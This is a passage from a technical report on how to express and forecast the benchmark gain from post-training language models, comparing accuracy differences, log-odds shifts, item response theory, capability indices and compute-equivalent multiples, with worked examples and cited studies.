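| 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 53% | 51% | 47% |
| 50% | 67% | 62% | 53% |
| 70% | 80% | 73% | 60% |
| 90% | 93% | 84% | 67% |

Breakage has little effect on a weak base model's score, because there are few successes to break, but it can outweigh the improvements in a strong one. Post-training stops helping when the base score reaches q/(q + r), which is about 78% in the middle column and 55% in the last. Huitfeldt and colleagues give a medical example in which a treatment prevents 95% of cases of an illness but causes it in 1% of people who would otherwise have stayed well. The treatment roughly doubles the number of cases if 0.5% of people would have fallen ill without it, and cuts the number by about three quarters if 5% would have.

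### Measuring rescue and breakage item by item

A medical trial cannot measure q and r without further assumptions, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. An evaluator can measure them for language models by giving the same items to the base model and the post-trained one and counting the answers that changed.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) measures how often post-training changed answers from wrong to right and from right to wrong on twelve benchmarks, with a correction for lucky guesses. One pair it compares is an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model and a version that DeepSeek trained on worked reasoning. In mathematics, 35.0% of all items went from wrong to right and 3.3% went from right to wrong. In a small "culture" category, with questions about sports and film recommendations, the figures were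 2.8% and 29.0%. A failure ratio models the mathematics result reasonably well but the culture result very poorly. Some of the changes from right to wrong may come from prompting, though, because the base models saw solved examples and the post-trained models generally did not.

Their figures also suggest that q is not fixed. For the Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, instruction tuning rescued 18.9%, 19.0%, 17.8% and 15.9% of the mathematics items. The larger base models failed far fewer items, so the share of failures rescued rose by about half from the smallest model to the largest. The physics students showed the same pattern. These are models of different sizes rather than checkpoints from one run, so the comparison is only suggestive of what happens during training.

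A likely reason is that post-training mostly fixes near misses, problems the base model already solves on some attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model failed before RL and solved after it. When sampled at random, the base model solved them on 23.5% of single attempts and solved each at least once in 64 attempts. An early checkpoint probably has fewer such near misses among its failures, and so a lower q. The fixed problems also aren't a random sample of the failures. Duan found that independent post-training runs on one base model tend to fix the same problems, but the set is specific to that model.

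Items that a model answers correctly only some of the time also complicate the counting. If a model has a 50% chance on an item both before and after post-training, comparing a single attempt from each version will show a change from wrong to right 25% of the time and from right to wrong 25% of the time. To account for this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran each model ten times on 2,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. Cacioli counted an item as changed only if its success rate moved by more than sampling noise would explain, using a test adapted from clinical psychology.

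Cacioli's pairs are successive releases of already post-trained models (Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3, at 7 to 8 billion parameters), not base and post-trained versions of one checkpoint. The results therefore give no estimate of q or r for post-training, but they do show that a small net change can hide many changes on individual items. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, from 44.9% to 47.7%, while 306 items reliably improved and 254 reliably got worse. (The paper gives conflicting counts of changed items for the Llama pair, 426 in one place and 591 in another.) Items with low success rates mostly improved and those with high rates mostly declined, partly because an item near 0% has little room to fall.

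A single attempt per item measured these changes poorly. For the Llama pair, comparing one answer from each model missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Three attempts per item were enough for a reliability of 0.90 (on a scale where 1 means no measurement noise), so estimating rescue and breakage better does not require many attempts.

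### The case for plain differences

None of the mechanisms described so far keeps the accuracy difference constant, but it is easy to construct one that does. Suppose that 30% of the items require something base models never do, such as following a strict instruction about length, and that post-training always supplies it. Pre-training improves accuracy only on the other 70% of items, which post-training doesn't affect. Post-training then raises accuracy from 10% to 40% early in the pre-training run and from 30% to 60% later. The gap stays at 30 points until the base model solves all of the other 70%.

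*Choosing a sensible contrast makes “prevalence bias” irrelevant in screening colonoscopy trials* describes a parallel case in medicine, a large screening trial in which some participants already had bowel cancer when it began. Removing different assumed numbers of these cases changed the ratio of cancer risks from 0.82 to as little as 0.48. The difference in risk stayed the same because the cases added equally to both groups. Items that a model solves with or without post-training likewise add equally to both scores.

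A second advantage is that differences average correctly. The overall gain on a benchmark is the mean of the gains on its items, so if each topic gains a fixed number of points, the total gain is fixed too. Ratios don't average this way. If a test has two equally large topics, post-training might remove 60% of failures on the first and 20% on the second. With a base score of 10% on both, the overall ratio of failures after post-training to failures before is 0.60. If a later base checkpoint scores 50% on the first topic and still 10% on the second, the overall ratio rises to 0.66, though neither topic's ratio has changed. The old ratio would forecast a post-trained score of 58% for that checkpoint, but the actual score would be 54%.

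Colnet and colleagues proved a general version of this. They considered measures whose overall value is a weighted average of their subgroup values, which excludes the odds ratio. Among these, only the difference (or a rescaled version of it) can separate the effect from the baseline both within subgroups and overall. The theorem does not imply that post-training adds the same number of points everywhere, and in the roulette example the difference depends on the baseline.

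Differences are also easy to read, which matters when other people act on the numbers. Colnet and colleagues cite two 1992 studies in which doctors' willingness to treat depended on the scale used to report the benefit, and health authorities now advise giving both absolute and relative effects. For a gap, it is enough to report the base score and the difference, because readers can calculate either ratio from them.

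Finally, the size of the difference is the same whether one counts successes or failures, but the ratio changes. *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions* uses data on COVID-19 deaths to show that switching between the ratio of death rates and the ratio of survival rates can change which group seems to benefit most from a treatment. It also proves that when both ratios show a larger benefit for the same group, the difference and the odds ratio do too. Computing both ratios is therefore a quick way to check whether the choice of scale matters when comparing two reference pairs. If one checkpoint goes from 10% to 40% and another from 30% to 70%, the success ratio makes the first gain larger (4 against 2.3) and the failure ratio makes the second larger (0.67 against 0.43, where lower is better), so which checkpoint gained more depends on the scale. If the second had gone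 from 30% to 45% instead, both ratios, the difference and the log-odds shift would all show a larger gain for the first.

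## Log-odds shifts and differences in estimated ability

Rescue and breakage rates count all of a model's failures the same, whether it nearly solved the item or had no chance. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational testing, gives each item its own difficulty. It is also the source of the usual argument for expressing the gap in log-odds.

### The Rasch model

The simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, puts models and items on a single scale. If a model has ability θ and an item has difficulty b, the probability p that the model gets the item right depends only on the difference between them:

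ln[p / (1 − p)] = θ − b.

A model has a 50% chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. The equation above can be derived by assuming that the model succeeds whenever θ plus random noise exceeds b, where the noise varies from one attempt to the next and follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one).

Now let post-training raise ability from θ to θ + Δ. The log-odds shift on an item is

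(θ + Δ − b) − (θ − b) = Δ.

The difficulty cancels, so easy and hard items shift by the same amount in log-odds. A sixfold increase in the odds (Δ = 1.79) takes an item from 1% to 6%, from 10% to 40%, from 50% to 86%, or from 90% to 98%. The gain in percentage points peaks at 42, for an item that goes from 29% to 71%, and shrinks towards zero for items that start near 0% or 100%.

Under the Rasch model, a given rise in ability shifts the log-odds of every item equally, whatever the starting ability. But the model doesn't imply that post-training gives a weak checkpoint and a strong one the same Δ, so a forecaster still has to assume or test that.

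The model also requires that post-training leave the relative difficulty of items unchanged. If Δ is positive, every item's true success rate must rise, so any change from right to wrong must be due to chance. In Cacioli's comparison of successive Qwen releases, 254 items got worse by more than chance would explain, which does not fit a strict Rasch shift. The model may still be a reasonable approximation for the average.

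### Discrimination

Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination α:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α(θ − b).

The shift on an item is now αΔ. If post-training adds one unit of ability, an item with α = 2 goes from 30% to 76%, while one with α = 0.5 goes from 30% to 41%. Discrimination is low when success depends heavily on something other than the ability in question, such as an ambiguous instruction.

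If all the items on a test have the same discrimination α, a forecaster who stays on that test can ignore it, because the reference pair and the new checkpoint share it. A forecaster who borrows a gap from another test has to multiply the shift by the new test's discrimination and divide it by the old one's. In the earlier invented example, post-training shifted task A by 1.79 logits and task B by 0.46. The same rise in ability would explain both shifts if task A's discrimination were 3.9 times task B's.

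### The probit version and d-prime

If the noise is normal instead of logistic, the scale becomes the probit, g(p) = z(p), where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The reference pair of 10% and 40% gives a gap of 1.03, and the forecasts stay close to the log-odds ones. For a base score of 30%, the probit forecast is 69% and the log-odds forecast is 72%. For a base score of 5%, they are 27% and 24%. The forecasts diverge more near the extremes, and for a base score of 1% they are 10% and 6%. Few tests have enough data in that range to show which scale is better.

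A related measure, d-prime, suits tasks where the model sorts cases into two classes. If H is the share of true cases it correctly flags and F is the share of false cases it wrongly flags, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Accuracy depends on both the ability to tell the classes apart and any preference for one answer, while d-prime measures the ability separately from the preference. Suppose a base model flags 20% of true cases and 5% of false ones. Its d-prime is 0.80, and its accuracy on a balanced test is 57.5%. If post-training removed the bias against flagging and left d-prime unchanged, accuracy would rise to 66%.

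In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) measured d-prime in six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions. When the models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, post-training lowered d-prime by 0.34 on average. On a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, several base models answered poorly and post-training corrected their answers. The same post-training can therefore worsen one judgement and improve another, even after allowing for answer bias.

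### Why average accuracy misleads

The Rasch argument concerns single items, but forecasters usually have an average score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering each item in one half of a test correctly and a 90% chance on each item in the other half, so its average is 50%. Post-training raises the odds sixfold on every item. Accuracy rises to 40% on the hard half and 98% on the easy half, for an average of 69%. The odds calculated from the averages rise only from 1 to 2.24, so the apparent odds ratio is about 2.2 instead of 6.

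This happens because the easy items had almost no room to improve, so they add little to the average gain however much their odds rise. Colnet and colleagues excluded the odds ratio from their theorem on averages because of the same property.

A shift that came out too small by a fixed proportion would do no harm, since the forecaster would apply the same understated shift to the next checkpoint. The trouble is that the understatement changes with the checkpoint. Here is the same test at three points in a training run, with post-training multiplying the odds by six each time:

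| Checkpoint | Hard half | Easy half | Average | Apparent odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.2% → 6.9% | 50% → 86% | 26% → 46% | 2.5 |
| Middle | 10% → 40% | 90% → 98% | 50% → 69% | 2.2 |
| Late | 50% → 86% | 98.8% → 99.8% | 74% → 93% | 4.4 |

A forecaster who applied the apparent shift from the middle checkpoint to the late one would predict 87%, but the late checkpoint reaches 93%. Someone comparing the three apparent ratios might also conclude that the log-odds scale had failed, even though it held exactly on every item.

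How much the difference between a log-odds shift and a shift in ability matters depends on how the test's item difficulties are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the average score plotted against ability is still close to a logistic curve, but flatter. With a standard deviation of 2 logits in difficulty, a true ability shift of 1.79 logits appears as a log-odds shift of about 1.12 at most base scores, and the error nearly cancels in the forecast. The problem is much worse for a test that combines a cluster of very easy items with a cluster of very hard ones. A histogram of item success rates, pooled over several models, will usually show which kind of test it is.

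### Fitting item by item

Item-level fitting avoids the problem by estimating the change in ability directly:

1. Collect right-or-wrong results for each item from a range of models, and fit a difficulty for every item.
2. Holding the difficulties fixed, find the ability that best explains the base model's results, and do the same for the post-trained model. The difference is Δ.
3. Estimate the new checkpoint's ability, add Δ, calculate its chance on every item, and average.

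In the example above, the late checkpoint has an ability of 2.20 on a scale where zero is halfway between the two clusters of items. Adding 1.79 gives 3.99, and a model with that ability has an expected score of 93%, which is correct.

Let T(θ) be the expected average test score of a model with ability θ. The template from the start of the report still applies, but g is now the inverse of T, which converts an average score into an ability. Under the Rasch model, the total number of correct answers contains all the information about ability, so a forecaster who has the fitted difficulties needs only the three average scores.

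A shortcut exists when no other models' results are available. Let p and p′ be the chances of success on an item before and after post-training. If the two models' attempts are independent, the chance that the item goes from wrong to right is (1 − p)p′, and the chance that it goes from right to wrong is p(1 − p′). Under the Rasch model, their ratio is

(1 − p)p′ / [p(1 − p′)] = e^Δ,

which is the same for every item and so stays the same when the counts are added up. On the two-cluster test, the middle checkpoint's post-training would turn 22.9% of items from wrong to right and 3.8% from right to wrong, and 22.9 / 3.8 recovers the true ratio of 6. In the earlier example of a score rising from 30% to 40%, with 15% of items newly right and 5% newly wrong, the estimate is a threefold rise in odds. The averages alone would suggest a factor of 1.6.

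The shortcut can give a misleading Δ when its assumptions fail. If post-training actually makes the model worse at some items, those items are counted among the changes from right to wrong, and the resulting Δ describes a uniform shift that didn't happen.

### Do newer models gain more on hard tasks?

In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single rise in ability describes progress well across successive generations of models. Recent gains appear to have moved towards harder tasks, and the team asked whether rising ability alone could explain this shift.

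They started with METR's records of AI agents attempting tasks, which METR grades by how long a human expert would take. They split the models at September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). They then fitted a Rasch model with fixed difficulties and a single ability that rises over time. The table gives the improvement in success rates, in percentage points a year:

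| Human time for the task | Before September 2024 | After | After, as the Rasch model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

The Rasch model largely reproduces the observed pattern of improvement, which is fastest on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes. A steady rise in ability adds the most percentage points where success rates are near 50%, and that region moves to longer tasks as AI models improve. A steady rise can therefore make hard tasks appear to be catching up. The Rasch model predicts where the gains fall better than it predicts their size. It predicts nearly twice the observed improvement on tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and well under the observed improvement on tasks of more than 4 hours.

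That leftover gain on the longest tasks could come from the models or from the software around them. Agents run inside a harness, a program that gives them tools and manages their steps, and newer models nearly always run in newer harnesses. When Meng and colleagues limited the data on the longest tasks to a single harness that was in use throughout, only one newer model remained.

They therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, which has competitive programming problems that models answer directly, without a harness. It had results for 66 dated models on 1,055 problems (322 easy, 383 medium and 350 hard). People assigned the difficulty labels before any model attempted the problems. This avoids circularity, because difficulties fitted to model results would partly absorb the pattern under study. The pooled success rates were 83% on easy problems, 45% on medium and 18% on hard.

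The analysis had two steps. The team estimated each model's ability θ from the easy and medium problems alone and froze it. They then fitted the hard problems with

ln[p / (1 − p)] = αθ + c + δ × (1 if the model is from September 2024 or later, otherwise 0),

where c is a constant for each problem and α is the discrimination of hard problems relative to the rest. The quantity of interest is δ, the extra log-odds that newer models have on hard problems beyond what their easier results predict.

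The data cannot determine α and δ together. Newer models are also abler, so a steeper α and a positive δ both predict that they will do better on hard problems. When the team tried to fit both, the sign of δ depended on where the calculation started. They fixed α at three values instead:

| Fixed discrimination α | Extra gain δ, in logits | 95% interval over problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.35 | 1.15 to 1.58 |
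| 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.48 to 0.99 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.67 |

Their best estimate of α is 0.83, but their main result uses the more cautious 1.00, which assumes that hard problems discriminate as well as the others. A gain of 0.40 logits would raise the success rate on hard problems from 18% to about 25%. The gain would disappear only if α were about 1.22. These figures include a small correction because the method found an effect of 0.08 in simulations that had no effect. The main estimate was 0.45 before the correction.

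The uncertainty depends on what we generalise to. The interval is 0.11 to 0.70 for new programming contests and 0.09 to 0.60 for new models. For new model families, the uncorrected interval is −0.25 to 0.73, which includes zero, and it is based on only eleven families.

OpenAI's models, which make up 18 of the 66, have a large influence on the result. Leaving them out reduces the uncorrected estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, whereas leaving out any other family gives between 0.44 and 0.55. Comparing older and newer models within the same families gives a corrected estimate of 0.52, but this falls to 0.19 without OpenAI, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.51. The result is fairly convincing for the existing collection of models but weak as a claim about developers in general.

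Other checks agree more on the direction of the effect than on its size. Using the Mantel-Haenszel method, which compares older and newer models of similar measured ability without assuming a logistic curve, the team found that the newer models had 1.84 times the odds of solving hard problems (0.61 logits). Older and newer models overlapped only at the lower abilities, so this comparison provides little evidence about the strongest models. Estimating ability from easy problems alone gave 0.72 before correction, and using medium problems alone gave 0.32. The team tried many specifications before settling on this design, which is a reason to give more weight to the spread of estimates than to any single one.

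The study compares models from two periods, nearly all of them post-trained, and the periods differ in pre-training, post-training and the amount of reasoning at test time. Its figure of 0.40 is therefore not an estimate of the gap between base and post-trained models. One lesson that still applies to base and post-trained pairs is to be careful when interpreting gains in points. If post-training adds more points on hard items for a later checkpoint than for an earlier one, a constant log-odds shift may be enough to explain the difference.

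A forecaster can also test the method by estimating Δ from a reference pair's easy and medium items, predicting the post-trained score on the hard items, and comparing it with the actual score. If the hard items gained more than predicted, the cause could be their discrimination or an extra effect of post-training on those items, and data from one pair can't show which. The forecaster may not need to know. If Δ and the extra effect are the same at each checkpoint, the shift on hard items is also constant, so the forecaster can use one shift for hard items and another for the rest.

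### One ability scale for many benchmarks

The same equations can connect tests that share no items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treated each benchmark as if it were one large item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. They fitted all three to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. The slope reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, through the flattening effect of averaging described above. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for a test designer, in which questions of widely varying difficulty cover a broad range of ability but leave few questions to measure any one level precisely.

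The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling all of them and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a commonsense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so one unit of capability is one logit on WinoGrande. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Capability also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so a forecaster can convert a rise in capability into a multiple of training compute.

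The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is one twentieth of the distance between those two models. What a point is worth on a given test depends on the slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, one of unusual machine-learning tasks (WeirdML) and one of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI):

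| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (logits per ECI point) | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

If post-training added 10 points of general ability, it would shift WeirdML scores by 0.8 logits and ARC-AGI scores by 2.1. A checkpoint scoring 30% on both would reach 49% on WeirdML and 78% on ARC-AGI. An index is attractive for gap corrections mainly because it offers a way to estimate the gap from other benchmarks when the target test has no reference pair of its own.

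Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This linearity depends on the assumption that benchmark scores follow logistic curves. If one end of the scale were stretched and the curves changed to match, they would fit the scores equally well, but a gap that had been constant in points would no longer be. A claim that the gap is constant in ECI points therefore needs evidence as much as a claim that it is constant in logits.

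Existing indices also contain little direct evidence about post-training, since most of their models are already post-trained. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.7. The July 2025 instruction-following and reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B score 139.0 and 144.8. The differences of 6.6 and 5.7 points are similar, but both are between two kinds of post-training, and the 90% intervals on the individual models are 3 to 7 points wide.

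Base checkpoints would be harder to place. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores near 0% or 100% barely change with ability. Weak models that qualify still have the least certain positions. The interval for LLaMA-7B, from 2023, is 86 to 103, compared with 155 to 158 for GPT-5.4. Many of the underlying scores also come from developers' own reports, which use different prompts and tools, so a base score and a post-trained score in the index may not meet the matching conditions for a reference pair.

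### Is one ability enough?

An index has one number per model, so it implies that a model's strengths all rise together. They largely do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Some of the remaining variation is not noise. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the combinations of benchmarks that explain the most variation between models. A general combination, in which all benchmarks count positively, explained about half of the variation. A second combination, of borderline statistical significance, distinguished models that are good at operating software but weaker at vision and mathematics. The models that fit this pattern most strongly were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI's *Claude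 overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models, though the shortfall in mathematics was under one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Researchers disagree even about how many abilities language models have. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one. The answer depends partly on which models are in the sample. Kearns (2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and concluded that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. A statistical model that let size influence several separate abilities predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than existing methods based on scaling laws.

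This is a serious problem for gap corrections, because a base model and its post-trained version are the same size. If the general factor mostly reflects what makes large models better than small ones, there is no particular reason for post-training to move a model along it. High correlations between benchmarks don't show that it would, because they would arise if a single ability drove every score, but also, as the Claudiness article points out, if developers worked on every skill at once. In the second case, post-training on software tasks might raise only software scores.

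A forecaster can estimate a separate rise in ability for each subject. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does something similar for finished models. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index, then recalculates each model's ability from mathematics or software benchmarks alone. Applying this method to a reference pair would give one Δ for mathematics and another for software. If the two were nearly equal, using a gap measured in other subjects would be easier to defend. If they differed by several points, the forecaster should use only benchmarks close to the target test and accept the wider error from having fewer of them.

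## Compute-equivalent multiples

The conversion from ability to training compute also works with a single benchmark instead of an index, if we know how base models' scores on that benchmark rise with compute.

### Fitting the curve and reading off the multiple

1. Collect base scores on the target test from models with different amounts of training compute. They should come from one family with one training recipe, and the prompt and scoring rule should match the reference pair's.
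2. Fit a curve f that gives accuracy as a function of the logarithm of compute.
3. Find C′, the compute at which the curve reaches the post-trained score.
4. Divide C′ by C, the compute that went into the reference checkpoint. The result is the multiple, M.
5. Multiply the new checkpoint's compute by M and read the forecast off the curve.

Davidson and colleagues ask for at least three compute-optimal models of different sizes before fitting a curve. A model is compute-optimal if no other balance of model size and data would have given a better score for the same compute.

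Suppose that base models in one family score 10% after 10^22 training operations and 30% after 10^23, and that post-training takes the first of these from 10% to 40%. The new checkpoint is the one at 30%. Many curves pass through two points, and the result depends on which one the forecaster draws:

| Shape of the base-model curve | Multiple M | Forecast for the 30% checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is a straight line in log compute | 32 | 60% |
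| −ln(accuracy) is a power law in compute | 26 | 62% |
| Log-odds are a straight line in log compute | 21 | 72% |

The first and last forecasts match those that the accuracy difference and the log-odds shift gave for the same numbers at the start of the report. If accuracy is linear in log compute, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, so a constant compute multiple is a constant accuracy difference. Likewise, if log-odds are linear in log compute, a constant multiple is a constant log-odds shift. The middle row uses the power law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted, which corresponds to a third scale. On a single test, the compute multiple is therefore the same scale as whichever measure of the base models' performance is linear in log compute. The slope of the line affects M but cancels out of the forecast.

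This makes the choice of scale partly testable, because a forecaster can find the shape of the curve from base models alone. The forecaster still has to assume that post-training is worth the same multiple for a weak checkpoint as for a strong one, since the curve cannot show this.

Step 4 can also give inaccurate forecasts when a checkpoint comes from an unfinished run. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which improves the model, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run tends to score below a finished model with the same compute. Suppose the 10% reference checkpoint had used 2 × 10^22 operations, twice what a finished model on the curve needs for that score. On the log-odds curve, the multiple would then be 10.6 instead of 21. This multiple still gives a forecast of 72% for another checkpoint equally far below the curve, but it gives 63% for a finished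 model on the curve. Forecasters can avoid the problem by dividing C′ by the compute at which the curve reaches the *base* score, provided they also place the new checkpoint on the curve by its score, because the calculation then doesn't use either checkpoint's actual compute.

### Borrowing another family's curve

Few model families have enough members to fit a good curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that extrapolating within a single family typically takes at least five models, and even five may not be enough. Their curves for two open families, Qwen1.5 and OPT, each extrapolated well on one task and badly on another. Pooling models from different families gives more points, but some families reach higher capability with the same compute.

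Their solution replaces compute with benchmark results and converts back at the end. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families and reduced them to three combined measures, which together explained about 97% of the variation. The first measure is close to an overall average, and it rises linearly with log compute within each family, along a different line for each. They then fitted a model's log-odds of success on a target task, P, as a weighted sum of the three measures, using all the families at once.

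To express P in units of compute, they chose Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, as the reference. Among Llama-2 models,

P = u + w × log10(C),

where w is the number of logits that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Solving for C gives the Llama-2 compute that would match any other model on that task:

log10(C) = (P − u) / w.

The result is an estimate of how much compute a Llama-2 model would need to perform as well. It is much more useful than raw compute for comparing model families. On tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, the combined measures predicted the performance of held-out models with far smaller errors than training compute did.

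The conversion has two weaknesses when used for gap corrections. Llama-2 comes in three sizes, so the conversion rate between logits and compute is based on a line through three models. The rate is also specific to each task, because the weights on the three measures differ between tasks. A model that specialises in code might match a large Llama-2 model on programming problems and a much smaller one on commonsense questions.

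### The link with log-odds

Multiplying compute by M adds w × log10(M) to the log-odds in the equation above. A log-odds shift of D therefore corresponds to a multiple of

M = 10^(D/w).

On one task, w is fixed, so a constant shift and a constant multiple are the same assumption. Between tasks they are different assumptions, because w varies a lot. The slopes below are from the fits that Ruan and colleagues published, and the other two columns follow from the formula:

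| Task | Slope w, in logits per tenfold compute | Forecast from a 10% base score if M = 10 | M for a sixfold rise in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), answering directly | 1.09 | 25% | 44 |
| Unscrambling words | 2.00 | 45% | 7.9 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.22 | 51% | 6.4 |
| Questions in Persian | 2.32 | 53% | 5.9 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 5.50 | 96% | 2.1 |

A forecaster who measured a tenfold multiple on one task and applied it to every task would predict modest gains on GSM8K and near-perfect subtraction. If they instead assumed the same log-odds shift on every task, they would predict 40% on all five. The slope has the same role here as discrimination in the ability models, and using one multiple for all tasks means assuming that post-training helps most where extra pre-training helps most.

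That could hold if post-training raised general ability the way more pre-training does. But Davidson and colleagues point out that additional pre-training tends to improve many skills together, while many post-training methods improve only a few. A model that learns to use a calculator gets better at arithmetic and little else. They warn that a method with a multiple of 5 on one benchmark is not necessarily as useful overall as five times the compute.

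The formula also shows why published multiples are so uncertain. The slope w is in the exponent, so small errors in it have large effects. In the earlier example, a shift of 1.79 logits and a slope of 1.35 give a multiple of 21. A slope of 1.05 would make it 51, and a slope of 1.65 would make it 12. This error cancels in a forecast for the same task, but it fully affects a forecast that applies the multiple to another task.

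### How much more compute, or how much less?

The procedure above measures how much *more* compute a base model would need to match a post-trained one. Davidson and colleagues point out that it would be equally valid to define the multiple by how much *less* compute a post-trained model needs to match a base one. The two definitions give the same value if the multiple is the same at every scale, but otherwise the values can differ greatly.

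An example comes from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. It is a form of elicitation that involves no training, but the arithmetic is the same. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without it and another to scores with it. With compute C in units of 10^21 operations, which is the unit that fits their data, the curves for Llama-2 models are:

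- direct answers: log-odds = 1.09 × log10(C) − 4.77
- chain of thought: log-odds = 2.04 × log10(C) − 5.53

The second curve is almost twice as steep, so the gap widens as models grow. Working out both definitions at the compute of the smallest Llama-2 model, and at ten times that, gives:

| | 8.4 × 10^22 operations | 8.4 × 10^23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with direct answers | 6.5% | 17% |
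| Accuracy with chain of thought | 17% | 61% |
| Extra compute needed without chain of thought | 9.5 times | 71 times |
| Compute saved with chain of thought | 3.3 times | 9.8 times |

The saving of 3.3 in the first column means that a model with chain of thought and 2.5 × 10^22 operations would match a direct-answering model with 8.4 × 10^22. So 3.3 is also the extra-compute multiple for the model with 2.5 × 10^22 operations. Correcting a checkpoint requires the extra-compute multiple, because the forecaster knows the base score and wants the post-trained one. A forecaster who took the saving of 3.3 from a paper and used it in step 5 would forecast 11% for the smaller Llama-2 model instead of 17%.

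The same table shows that the multiple is not constant across models. A forecaster who measured the multiple of 9.5 on the smaller model and applied it to the larger one would predict 37%, far below the fitted 61%. A constant log-odds shift gives the same 37%, as the identity requires. The researchers fitted both curves to models with no more compute than the one in the first column, and the curves accurately predicted the performance of stronger models. The predictions for direct answers were somewhat off for models released after the curves were published.

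Their fits also suggest that the base score on the target test isn't enough to predict the gap. When they rewrote each fit as a weighted sum of benchmark scores, MMLU's weight rose from 1.53 for direct answers to 5.03 for chain of thought, while HellaSwag's fell from 1.22 to −0.10. Of two base models with the same GSM8K score, the one with more general knowledge could therefore gain more from chain of thought. Changing the unit can't fix this, because every scale in this report starts from the base score alone.

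### A multiple of 1,200,000

Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain in 2023, using figures from published papers rather than running experiments. For most methods they found only a lower bound, by finding a small model with the method that beat a bigger model without it. For example, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the base GPT-3 with 175 billion on three benchmarks. Every GPT-3 model was trained on the same amount of text, so compute was proportional to size, and the multiple had to be more than 130. Such a bound is more trustworthy than a point estimate because it doesn't require a curve. Most of the methods they surveyed had multiples above 5, and some above 20, while typically using less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training.

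The bounds are probably still generous. Where a paper allowed several comparisons on one benchmark, the bound generally comes from the highest. Researchers also tend to publish comparisons with bigger models when the results make their method look good. The 3,900 figure for InstructGPT on instruction following is the product of two bounds, 30 for supervised fine-tuning and 130 for RL. It is based on how often human judges preferred the model's answers, which is what the RL stage trained the model to improve.

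For Minerva they fitted a curve. Minerva is Google's PaLM language model after further training on scientific and mathematical text, at about 10% of PaLM's original compute. The estimates assume that accuracy is a straight line in log compute:

| Test | Multiple from fine-tuning alone | Multiple with majority voting added |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1,700 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses (university science) | 67 | 2,400 |
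| GSM8K | 5 | 6 |
| MMLU science questions | 5 | 12 |

In majority voting, the model generates many solutions to a problem and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues judged some of these figures implausibly high and attributed this to the straight line.

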